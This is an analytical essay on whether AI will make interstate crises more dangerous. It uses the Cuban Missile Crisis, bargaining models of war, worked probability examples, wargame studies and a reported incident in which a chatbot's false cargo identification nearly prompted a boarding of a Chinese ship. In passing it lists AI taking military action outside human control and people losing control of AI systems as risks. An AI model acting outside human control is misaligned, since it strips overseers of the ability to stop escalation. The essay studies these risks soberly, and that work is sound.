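# Assessing claims that AI will change how states behave in crises

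## Crises between states and the ways AI could enter them

An international crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to important interests, limited time to respond and a raised chance of war. Strategists, AI developers and governments disagree about how artificial intelligence will affect these confrontations. Some expect it to push leaders towards escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. Others expect it to steady leaders, or to change little. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes two of these views. The first is that a state could be tempted to launch a disarming strike if a rival is approaching superintelligent AI. The second, which Lonergan credits to the analyst Edward Geist, is that AI will help armies deceive each other, so nobody can be confident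 of destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons and deterrence survives. Judging these claims requires some understanding of what leaders in a crisis have to work out and why states that could settle sometimes fight, questions that are much older than AI.

The definition above is close to one that political scientists have used for decades to count crises. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, record a foreign policy crisis when a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. The project's current dataset holds 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. All three conditions are perceptions, so a government that misreads a harmless exercise can be in a crisis, while one that misses real preparations for an attack may not be. Anything that changes what leaders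 believe can therefore start or prevent a crisis, even if no troops move.

### What leaders had to judge in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Two days later President John F. Kennedy met his advisers. According to the JFK Library's transcript of the taped meeting, they repeatedly discussed how strong the other side was, what it wanted, and how much time the Americans had.

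During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials knew less than they needed to about the forces in Cuba. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could not tell Kennedy where Cuba's MiG-21 fighters were, what they could do, or whether nuclear warheads had reached the island. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, puts the Soviet force at about 43,000 people by mid-October 1962 and counts 104 tactical nuclear warheads, for short-range weapons, that Moscow sent without Washington's knowledge. American officials did not learn of the warheads until 1992. In a memorandum of 2 November 1962, included in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the plans for invading Cuba "adequate and feasible", provided that no battlefield nuclear weapons were used.

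Soviet intentions were even harder to judge. Kennedy asked what the Russians stood to gain. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might want Americans to learn how it felt to live near hostile missiles, or might want something to trade for Berlin. Rusk then admitted that he could not see how going so far was rational. According to Morgan, historians have since almost entirely dropped the Berlin explanation and give most weight to the imbalance in long-range missiles and to the defence of Cuba.

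American officials disagreed even about the deadline. McNamara insisted that any air strike come before the missiles were operational, because the Soviets might launch whatever the bombs missed. Rusk doubted that this was the critical point, because firing those missiles would mean general nuclear war, a much larger decision for Moscow than whether to use them before losing them. Taylor wanted complete surprise and better photographs of the targets, and conceded that the Americans could never time a strike perfectly because they would not know exactly when the missiles would be ready.

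Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left room for talks. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. According to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, which the United States did in April 1963. Both governments preferred this deal to war, but they nearly failed to reach it.

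### The bargaining model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states go to war when both would be better off with a settlement. War kills people and costs money, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree to that result without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement they would both have preferred, not just that someone had a motive to fight.

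In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in total, such as territory they can divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A *c*A and costs B *c*B, both measured in shares of the prize. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*A to A on average, so A will accept any larger share in peace. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B to B on average, so B will let A have any share smaller than *p* + *c*B. The settlements between those two limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range.

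Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, so A accepts any share above 0.5. War is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B will let A have any share below 0.7. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from a war. The range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war is 0.2 wide, which is the sum of the amounts they would lose by fighting.

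If A grows stronger and both sides can see it, the bargaining range shifts in A's favour but does not close. If war would bring smaller losses, the range narrows, but some of it remains as long as fighting causes any loss at all. The claim that AI will make one side stronger therefore implies that this side will get better terms, but a further argument is needed to show that it affects the chance of war.

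The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not be gamblers who would choose a coin toss for the whole prize over a guaranteed half. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon defends this last assumption by pointing out that states can pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. He thinks domestic politics is usually the reason when states treat a throne or a province as all-or-nothing.

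Two main obstacles to a deal remain. The first is private information combined with reasons to misrepresent it. Each government knows things about its own forces and willingness to fight that the other does not, and each can get better terms by looking tougher than it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan was ready to compromise if Russia would, but many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Japan could not correct this view, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Two such governments may estimate their strength so differently that neither can see the range of deals both would accept, although it exists.

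The second obstacle is that a shift in power can make a promise worthless. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it might offer generous terms for years ahead. Once it is strong, it will have an incentive to demand more, and no court can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now. On Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later more than a future attack. He sees this logic in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, as its leaders watched Russian military power grow. Powell (2006) extends the argument and traces several kinds of bargaining failure to large, rapid shifts in power.

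### Striking first

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. People often confuse the two, and each requires different evidence. McNamara's air strike would have been preventive, because he argued from what the missiles could do once they were ready and did not suggest that Moscow was about to fire them.

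Pre-emption becomes a danger when crisis stability is low. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each of whom would do best by shooting the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. In the model, the advantage of striking first is the difference between A's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if it waits and B attacks first. Peaceful bargains can hold only while this difference is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 in the example. A second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, protects crisis stability because it makes even a successful first strike ruinous for the attacker.

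Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first is often large enough to rule out every bargain. Even European leaders in July 1914, who held extreme views about that advantage, did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Fearon thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of bargains both sides would accept and make the other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

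### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single rational player, though Fearon does not claim that real states are like that. He also reports a fact that fits poorly with part of his own theory. If private information about military strength were a common cause of war, a leader who met unexpected firmness should conclude that the opponent was probably stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no crisis in which this had clearly happened, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's will to fight.

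The Cuban missile crisis offers many examples of what is missing. Leaders and their analysts misperceive. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from declassified CIA papers that American intelligence was so sure Moscow would not risk putting nuclear weapons in Cuba that it discounted growing evidence that Moscow was doing so. Bureaucracies also filter what reaches leaders. Morgan describes how a small group of senior officials, nervous after two incidents involving U-2s elsewhere, stopped direct flights over the middle of the island for five weeks, just as the missiles were arriving. Earlier discovery would have left more time for diplomacy. Subordinates also act on their own. On 27 October a Soviet general in Cuba authorised shooting down a U-2, although Khrushchev had forbidden it, and Kennedy's advisers could not understand why Moscow was firing at them while offering terms.

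Both leaders also faced political pressure at home. Kennedy had congressional elections in November and critics who called his Cuba policy timid. Khrushchev's farm reforms had failed and he needed a success. Neither paid much attention to the other's troubles. A claim about AI can be sound for the model's two calculating players and still be wrong for governments like these, where someone has to pass the AI's output upwards and someone else has reasons not to want it.

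### Four routes for AI

Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity: a general-purpose technology that armed forces build into other things, and no weapon in itself. It follows that "AI" cannot affect a crisis in general. It has to do so by some route, and there are four to keep apart:

1. AI changes military strength.
2. AI changes the cost of using force.
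3. AI changes what leaders know and how fast they must act.
4. Leaders believe that AI has done one of these things, whether or not it has.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give an example of how AI could affect military strength. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Missile submarines deter because they are hard to find. If an enemy could find them, a country that relied on them might lose its second-strike force, and crisis stability with it. The harm would come from a new advantage in striking first or from the speed of the change, because greater strength alone would only change the terms of a settlement.

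The senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI could lower the political costs of war, for instance by making it look riskless. In the bargaining model, lower costs narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. But that range depends on the total cost of war, including any harm the enemy inflicts in return. Using an uncrewed aircraft removes the risk to a pilot but doesn't protect cities within range of retaliation, so the claim that AI lowers the costs of war is more persuasive for a skirmish than for a war between nuclear powers.

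The same software often affects both what leaders know and how much time they have. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways in which existing AI could enter a decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine's own response, say to a cyberattack, begins the hostilities. The other is decision-support software, which gathers information, interprets it or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. Better inferences about a rival's plans should help deterrence, Lonergan argues, but a threat that machines carry out too fast for anyone to halt gives the rival less reason to think that backing down will keep it safe. Software that drew the right conclusion from agents' reports in September 1962 would have given Kennedy extra weeks, but he would have lost that time if software had also treated McNamara's deadline as fixed.

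Beliefs about AI could affect a crisis even if the technology does not work. Around 1960 many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and bombers. Satellites helped to establish in 1961 and 1962 that the United States was ahead. In Morgan's account, the imaginary "missile gap" sharpened tensions and contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe, including the Jupiters in Turkey, which Khrushchev resented and whose removal he later negotiated. An imaginary AI gap could have similar effects and would be harder to dispel, since satellites cannot photograph what a model is able to do. Leaders can also be wrong about their own systems. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will mistake fluent output for reasoned judgement and defer to it.

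Before an AI capability can move from the laboratory into service, a military has to buy the system, connect it to data and weapons, test it, train people on it and change its procedures. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on this process of assimilation, and compared a force that cannot manage it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Erskine and Miller list agreements from late 2024 under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI brought their models into American defence work, and they think more direct use in decisions about war is imminent. The agreements are good evidence that defence organisations have access to the models, but weak evidence that anyone will consult one when a president has to make a decision in a crisis. Kennedy's advisers made the same kind of distinction between missiles that had arrived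 in Cuba and missiles that could fire. Still, a capability can matter before it enters service, because a rival may believe that it is already in use, or may decide to act before it is.

Much of the argument about AI and crises concerns events that have not happened, so it helps to distinguish scenarios, forecasts and wargames. A scenario is a reasoned account of one possible future, used to test plans, and it need not be a prediction. A forecast states how likely a defined event is by a defined date. A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. The submarine passage in Pruet and colleagues is a scenario, and they say that they avoid predictions about timelines. It is therefore better to ask whether each step follows from the one before, from faster science to a detectable submarine to a leader tempted to strike, than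 to object that tenfold progress by 2030 is unlikely, which they did not forecast.

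## Breaking a claim into steps that can be checked

Two articles from 2026 have headlines that seem to contradict each other but could both be right. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could set off a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that AI is not about to start one. In Slovic and Lin's account, people still make the fatal decision and AI makes them worse at it, which is compatible with the second headline. It is hard to tell what the two sides disagree about, because neither headline specifies what the AI would do, whose decision it would affect or how much difference it would make.

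### Stating the claim

The claim that "AI will make crises more dangerous" can be tested once it specifies a capability, the states involved, a kind of crisis, a date and a comparison. For example, it might become the claim that, by the end of 2028, American officials who use language models to summarise intelligence during a confrontation with China at sea will decide to use force sooner than officials who get the same intelligence from human analysts. A researcher could test that in an exercise.

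A claim needs to specify the AI capability, because "AI" covers both a program that finds submarines and a chatbot that reads cargo lists, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. It also needs to specify the states, because few can build the most advanced systems. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of the research organisation RAND argues that no emerging power has the necessary combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy. Chorev also expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn a lead in AI into dominance. The kind of crisis matters because a clash between two states with second-strike forces gives leaders reasons for caution that a border skirmish may not. The claim also needs a date, because a prediction without one can never be shown to be wrong.

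The step writers most often leave out is the comparison. In 1962 the CIA misjudged what Khrushchev would risk in Cuba without any help from AI, so an AI system that makes mistakes is a new danger only if its mistakes are more frequent, more serious or harder to catch than those of the people it replaces. It also matters whether the comparison is with a world without military AI or with the systems that armed forces already use.

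### Six steps from a capability to a war

The version above is about the speed of a decision, and it takes further argument to get from there to war. Most claims about AI and crises depend on a chain of six steps:

1. The capability exists.
2. A state fields it.
3. It has the stated effect.
4. Leaders notice the effect, or believe in it.
5. They act differently.
6. The outcome of the crisis changes.

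Testing an AI system can help show whether it has a capability, but a failed test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Pruet and colleagues point out that models now fail many tasks when they reason briefly but can do them when given enough computing power to reason at length. They also list capabilities that nobody can yet date or measure, such as devising better strategies and negotiating tactics than people can.

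The best evidence for the stated effect comes from trials against an opponent who adapts. A claim skips part of this step if it gives the new capability to one side and assumes the other will not respond. A RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, finds that AI will help armed forces find targets by combining data from many sensors, but that the other side can use AI to run elaborate deceptions. Neither hiding nor finding would then have a settled advantage. If the same holds under water, a tenfold speed-up in sensing research would not by itself expose missile submarines.

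Leaders' beliefs are a separate step, which can be checked against interviews, internal documents and budgets. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Leaders who hear both may act on a capability that does not exist or ignore one that does. A chain can also start with a belief, without any of the earlier steps, as it did with the imaginary missile gap.

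Experiments, wargames and the records of past crises can show whether people act differently. Showing that the outcome changes is much harder, because wars are rare and no crisis happens twice.

### Having AI and using it

Analysts who move quickly from a laboratory result to a military balance usually skip the second step. Danzig's remark to Pruet and colleagues about the feast and the wired jaw was about this gap. Other people they interviewed attributed it to the difficulty of moving large organisations and persuading national leaders, and to an uneven understanding of AI among civilian and military chiefs. One expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, another briefing will not help much, and officials need to train and experiment with the systems themselves.

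Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. Yet as of February 2026, when they wrote, output on that scale had not changed the foundations of any nation's power. They suggest that the models may not have been good enough, or that people may not yet have worked out how to use them, much as factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

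Figures on AI adoption need careful interpretation. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview, the military analyst Paul Scharre says the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race, because AI takes only about 1% of the American defence budget. But software is cheaper than ships, so a small share of spending can pay for a lot of use. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. That is at most three or four prompts per person a week, and the total doesn't show how many were related to a decision to use force.

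Slow adoption matters more for some claims than for others. The claim that AI will expose submarines depends on a navy assimilating the technology, so slow adoption makes it less likely to come true by any given date. But the claim that AI will mislead someone may require only a single analyst with a chatbot. Slow adoption can even make this more likely, if people get the tools before they develop the habit of checking them.

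### The Chinese ship

An episode in the spring of 2026 shows how a single error can pass through several steps. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that during the war with Iran an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, as relayed in the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, a Special Operations Command analyst had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard report and sent it out.

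Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. The first five steps had happened: a system could produce a convincing report, it was in use, it produced a false report, officers believed the report, and they acted on it. The officials' check kept these steps from changing the outcome.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further, saying that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and the fighting would have had to grow into a nuclear war that killed everyone. The episode provides no evidence about any of those steps. It is good evidence that a false AI-assisted report can lead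 to an operation, though the account relies on four unnamed people and the Pentagon did not comment.

This case also lacks a comparison with analysts working without AI. Nobody has said publicly what the chatbot misread, or which checks the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation, so it is unclear whether an analyst would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Counting those errors, recording where each was caught, and making a matching count for reports written without AI would do more to settle the question than another dramatic case.

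### A worked example

Numbers force a claim to show its weakest step, even when they are guesses. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a certain kind of crisis carries a 10% chance of war. Leaders use AI advice with probability 0.6, the advice shortens their deliberation with probability 0.5, and shorter deliberation adds 5 percentage points to the chance of war. On average the claim is worth

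0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 points,

which takes the chance of war from 10% to 11.5%.

The multiplication treats the first two steps as unrelated, which they may not be. Leaders might turn to AI mainly in fast-moving crises, where its advice is also most likely to cut deliberation short. If the probability that both things happen is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the expected effect is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. The original estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 can stay the same, because each is an average over all crises of this kind. An analyst can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. Here the advice would shorten deliberation in 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, of the crises in which leaders used it.

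The advice might also help, say by correcting a false belief about what the enemy is doing. Counting only the harmful route assumes that this helpful one has no effect. If there is a 0.2 chance that the advice removes 5 points, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. The net effect is then an increase of 0.5 points if the first two steps are unrelated, or 1.5 points if they tend to occur together.

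The least certain number in the example is the 5 points, and the result is proportional to it. If it were 1 point instead, the claimed rise would be only 0.3 points. The historical record is too small to supply the 5-point figure. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11.5% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 6,700 crises with AI advice and as many without. The International Crisis Behavior Project has counted 512 crises of all kinds in a century. Evidence for a claim of this size therefore has to come from the separate steps.

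Multiplying many steps can also make a real risk look negligible. Six steps with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.26. If an analyst splits each step in two and cautiously gives each half 0.8, the same risk comes out at 0.07. People seldom give a step 0.99 even when they should, so the underestimate tends to grow with each added step. A chain also describes only one route to war. If five separate routes each added 1.5 points and the effects summed, the chance of war would rise from 10% to 17.5%, and an analyst who dismissed each route as too small to matter would miss that increase. Vivid stories lead to the opposite error, because each added detail makes a story easier to believe even though it can only make the story less probable.

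### Two published attempts

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the direct rivalry of the great powers matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe. To find out how such a conflict could draw in the great powers, they multiply four terms:

rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation).

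They then judge how AI might change the terms in their models, using words from the British intelligence services' scale of likelihood. In the clearest example, terrorism, they judge that skills brought out of war zones are unlikely to raise the number of attempts at catastrophic attacks but likely to raise the share that succeed, and they call an increase in severity a realistic possibility. A critic can accept two of these judgements and dispute the third, which isn't possible with a general warning about AI and terrorism.

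The method also has limits, most of which Kempkey and colleagues state. Their likelihood words describe the direction of a change, not its size, so "highly likely" can refer to a tiny increase. This means the terms can't be usefully multiplied when they move in different directions. If AI draws great powers into more conflicts but also helps them calm those conflicts down, whether the risk rises or falls depends on the sizes of the two effects. Every judgement also depends on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups, and they do not estimate when that might happen. They leave out interactions between their pathways, and warn that this could hide effects that reinforce one another or count a shared cause twice. They give no parameters for the danger that people lose control of AI systems altogether, because the result would be falsely precise.

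Kempkey and colleagues mislabel the product in the formula as the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict. That probability should not include the rate at which smaller conflicts occur, but the formula does. With that rate included, the product is closer to a frequency, the number of great-power wars to expect over a period by this route.

Kempkey and colleagues' reading of history is also open to dispute. No Cold War proxy conflict turned into a direct great-power war, which they attribute to careful and sometimes barely successful management, helped by direct communication and having hours to decide. That record is also consistent with the risk having been low all along. They conclude that the evidence poorly supports the idea that smaller conflicts matter much less, at least for great-power war and terrorism. But they do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other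 causes, so they have not quantified the comparison they began with.

Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak took the other approach, setting out several hypotheses and asking what would stop each one. Their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has the title *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. As RAND summarises it, AI could:

- shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger side into aggression;
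- prompt a preventive attack by a state that fears falling behind;
- make aggression look cheaper in lives and equipment;
- cause upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect abroad;
- take military action by accident or outside human control;
- give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises and avoid escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight add safeguards.

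Separating the hypotheses is useful because each needs different evidence and a different remedy. Better testing might prevent an accident, but it wouldn't reassure a state that fears a rival's growth. The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. A crisis with an 11.5% chance of war will probably end peacefully, so someone can agree that AI probably won't cause the next big war and still think it raises the risk meaningfully.

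A harder problem is that AI may weaken the restraints that Burdette and colleagues rely on. Bad advice from AI would affect how well leaders manage a crisis, and an accident outside human control is by definition a failure of oversight. This is Kempkey and colleagues' central argument. They expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate while reducing the time and trustworthy information that leaders have used to contain it. The restraints' past success is therefore only partial evidence that they will hold, and whether they will still needs to be tested.

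### Claims that nobody had tested

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that writers have explored the destabilising effects of AI only through literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that their hypotheses "have not been tested". It adds that these writers often ignore the chance that better information will reduce tension.

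CSIS then ran its own test in early 2023. It recruited 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and asked them to advise a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. It randomly assigned them to two groups, which received the same briefing except that only one was given intelligence on Purple's AI. Purple's moves were scripted and grew more violent over three rounds, ending with widespread conventional strikes.

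The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, which parts of Purple's forces they targeted, or their estimates of nuclear risk. But in the last round, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a more aggressive conventional response, although they stayed below the nuclear threshold. Some argued for escalating to end the fighting.

CSIS takes the similarities between the two groups as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The experiment tested the effect of uncertainty about the rival's AI, which belongs to the fourth and fifth steps. With 29 players, it could detect only a large difference, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and a group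 whose rival has no AI.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, tested another step, the idea that machines make war easier to justify to the public because fewer soldiers die. In its scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against one version of the claim, in which voters hold leaders back until robots reduce the number of soldiers killed. It is weaker evidence about leaders who do not need the public's consent.

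*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment on British members of parliament and the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening countries such as the United Kingdom with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

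The technology is not a great obstacle, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. The experiment provides evidence on whether people believe the threat and what they say they would do about it. It doesn't show whether any government would hand over such a decision, or whether legislators facing a real attack would choose as they did in a survey. The implications for the risk of nuclear war are also unclear. If Britain backs down, that crisis is less likely to end in a nuclear war, but a Russian government that expected Britain to back down would have more reason to start the next crisis.

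## Checking claims that AI makes attack more tempting

AI could make attack more tempting in two ways. A government might come to believe that a rival's AI will leave it much weaker in a few years, and prefer a war now to the terms it would have to accept then. Or AI might leave a government with less to lose by using force. The first claim is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and the second is usually about robotic weapons.

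### A state that expects to grow weaker

Suppose that a declining state and a rising state have to divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later, such as the revenue of a province in two successive decades. If they fight now, the declining state wins with probability 0.7, and the winner takes both prizes. Fighting costs the declining state 0.1. War is therefore worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

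Peace can give the declining state at most the first prize, worth 1, plus whatever the rising state concedes of the second. When the second prize comes up, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 0.2, it can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the second prize. Peace is then worth no more than 1.1, so the declining state attacks. If its chance drops only to 0.5, it can expect 0.4 from the second prize. Peace can then be worth up to 1.4, so the declining state waits.

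Both sides lose something by fighting. If the rising state would also lose 0.1, war is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. It would do better to give the declining state the first prize and 0.4 of the second, a total of 1.4, and keep 0.6 for itself. But once it is strong it can keep 0.9 of the second prize without a fight, so the declining state has no reason to believe its promise to settle for 0.6.

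In this example, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than its present chance of losing, which is 0.3. A stronger state would therefore attack over a smaller expected fall. With a 0.9 chance of winning today, it would attack to prevent any fall of more than 0.1. A state with an even chance would never attack, because war would be worth 0.9 to it and peace could give it 1 straight away. These thresholds assume that the rising state will give up all of the first prize if necessary. If pride or domestic politics stops it from offering that much, smaller shifts can lead to war.

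Leaders will rarely know how much AI will shift the balance of power. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning a war will either fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.7. If it stays at 0.7, the state can expect 0.6 of the second prize, and peace can be worth 1.6. If the state gives the fall probability *q*, peace is worth at most 1.1*q* + 1.6(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 1.3, the value of attacking now, only when *q* is above 0.6. The state therefore waits if it thinks the fall is 50% likely, but attacks if it thinks the fall is 70% likely.

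The calculation so far assumes that winning the war ends the rival's rise. An attack on AI may not end it, because a state that loses its data centres may still have its researchers, copies of its models and a new reason to hurry. Suppose victory wins the first prize but stops the AI only with probability *s*. If it fails to stop the AI, the rival recovers and leaves the attacker 0.1 of the second prize. Even if the fall to 0.2 is certain, war now beats peace only when *s* is above about 0.68. If *s* is 0.8 and the fall itself is in doubt, the attacker has to be about 80% sure the fall is coming, instead of 60%. A claim that AI makes attack more tempting therefore has to show both that leaders fear a rival's AI and that they believe force would stop it.

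### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

The fullest study of this question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, and they ask what its political effects would be if progress continues, leaving aside whether it will. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their final version:

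- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

The fourth variable is easy to overlook. The example above assumes that the rising state will take everything it can. If the declining state expected to receive 0.4 of the second prize, because it trusted the rising state or had something that state needed, peace could be worth 1.4 to the declining state, and it would not attack however far its military chances fell. The same AI could therefore give a state reason to attack an enemy but not an ally.

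Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They found that states are more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive "attacks", a broader category that can include action short of war. According to Clark, it finds the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

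The two-period example suggests one explanation for the finding about monopolies. A state that has AGI alone is at its strongest, so even a modest expected decline can make war attractive. A state that is behind has more to lose in the future, but it would be starting a war from a weaker position. Warnings that China might attack American AI laboratories therefore cover only part of the risk, and perhaps the smaller part, since the United States, if it were ahead, might attack to keep its lead.

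Clark sees a dilemma for people who brief governments, because convincing leaders that AGI is immensely powerful could make them more willing to attack. This reasoning considers only one of the four variables, and the same briefing could also explain that a strike would probably fail or that a rival would retaliate. The study also points to a more practical remedy, which is to disperse, harden and duplicate data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

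### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

The temptation to attack depends heavily on how suddenly an advantage would arrive. A rising state can compensate its rival only out of what it has now, so it can compensate for a slow shift in power more easily than a sudden one. Pruet and colleagues distinguish three ways AI capabilities might respond to more computing power and other resources. The capabilities might improve gradually, improve abruptly, or become extraordinary in narrow areas while remaining ordinary elsewhere, which the researchers call "spiky" AI.

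They then imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the weaker nation can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker nation loses by attacking and would not suffer an unacceptable loss by waiting. If AI quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may harm the weaker nation more than the war an attack would bring. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is useful for more than defence.

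Uneven progress is harder to assess. An AI that is exceptional at breaking into computers might threaten a rival's military communications without doing much for its owner's economy. The rival could respond by protecting those communications, which is easier than matching a general advance. But a narrow skill can also make a preventive attack more likely to succeed. A state could use the ability to break into computers to sabotage someone else's AI, so a sharp improvement in that ability could raise *s* in the example even if it barely changed the balance of power.

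The evidence Pruet and colleagues report does not settle which case applies. Improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to arrive together, which suggests a broad lead, since the group that reaches one important threshold first may be first to reach many. They also report that only a few countries produce the most advanced models but many groups are not far behind, so the lead may be short.

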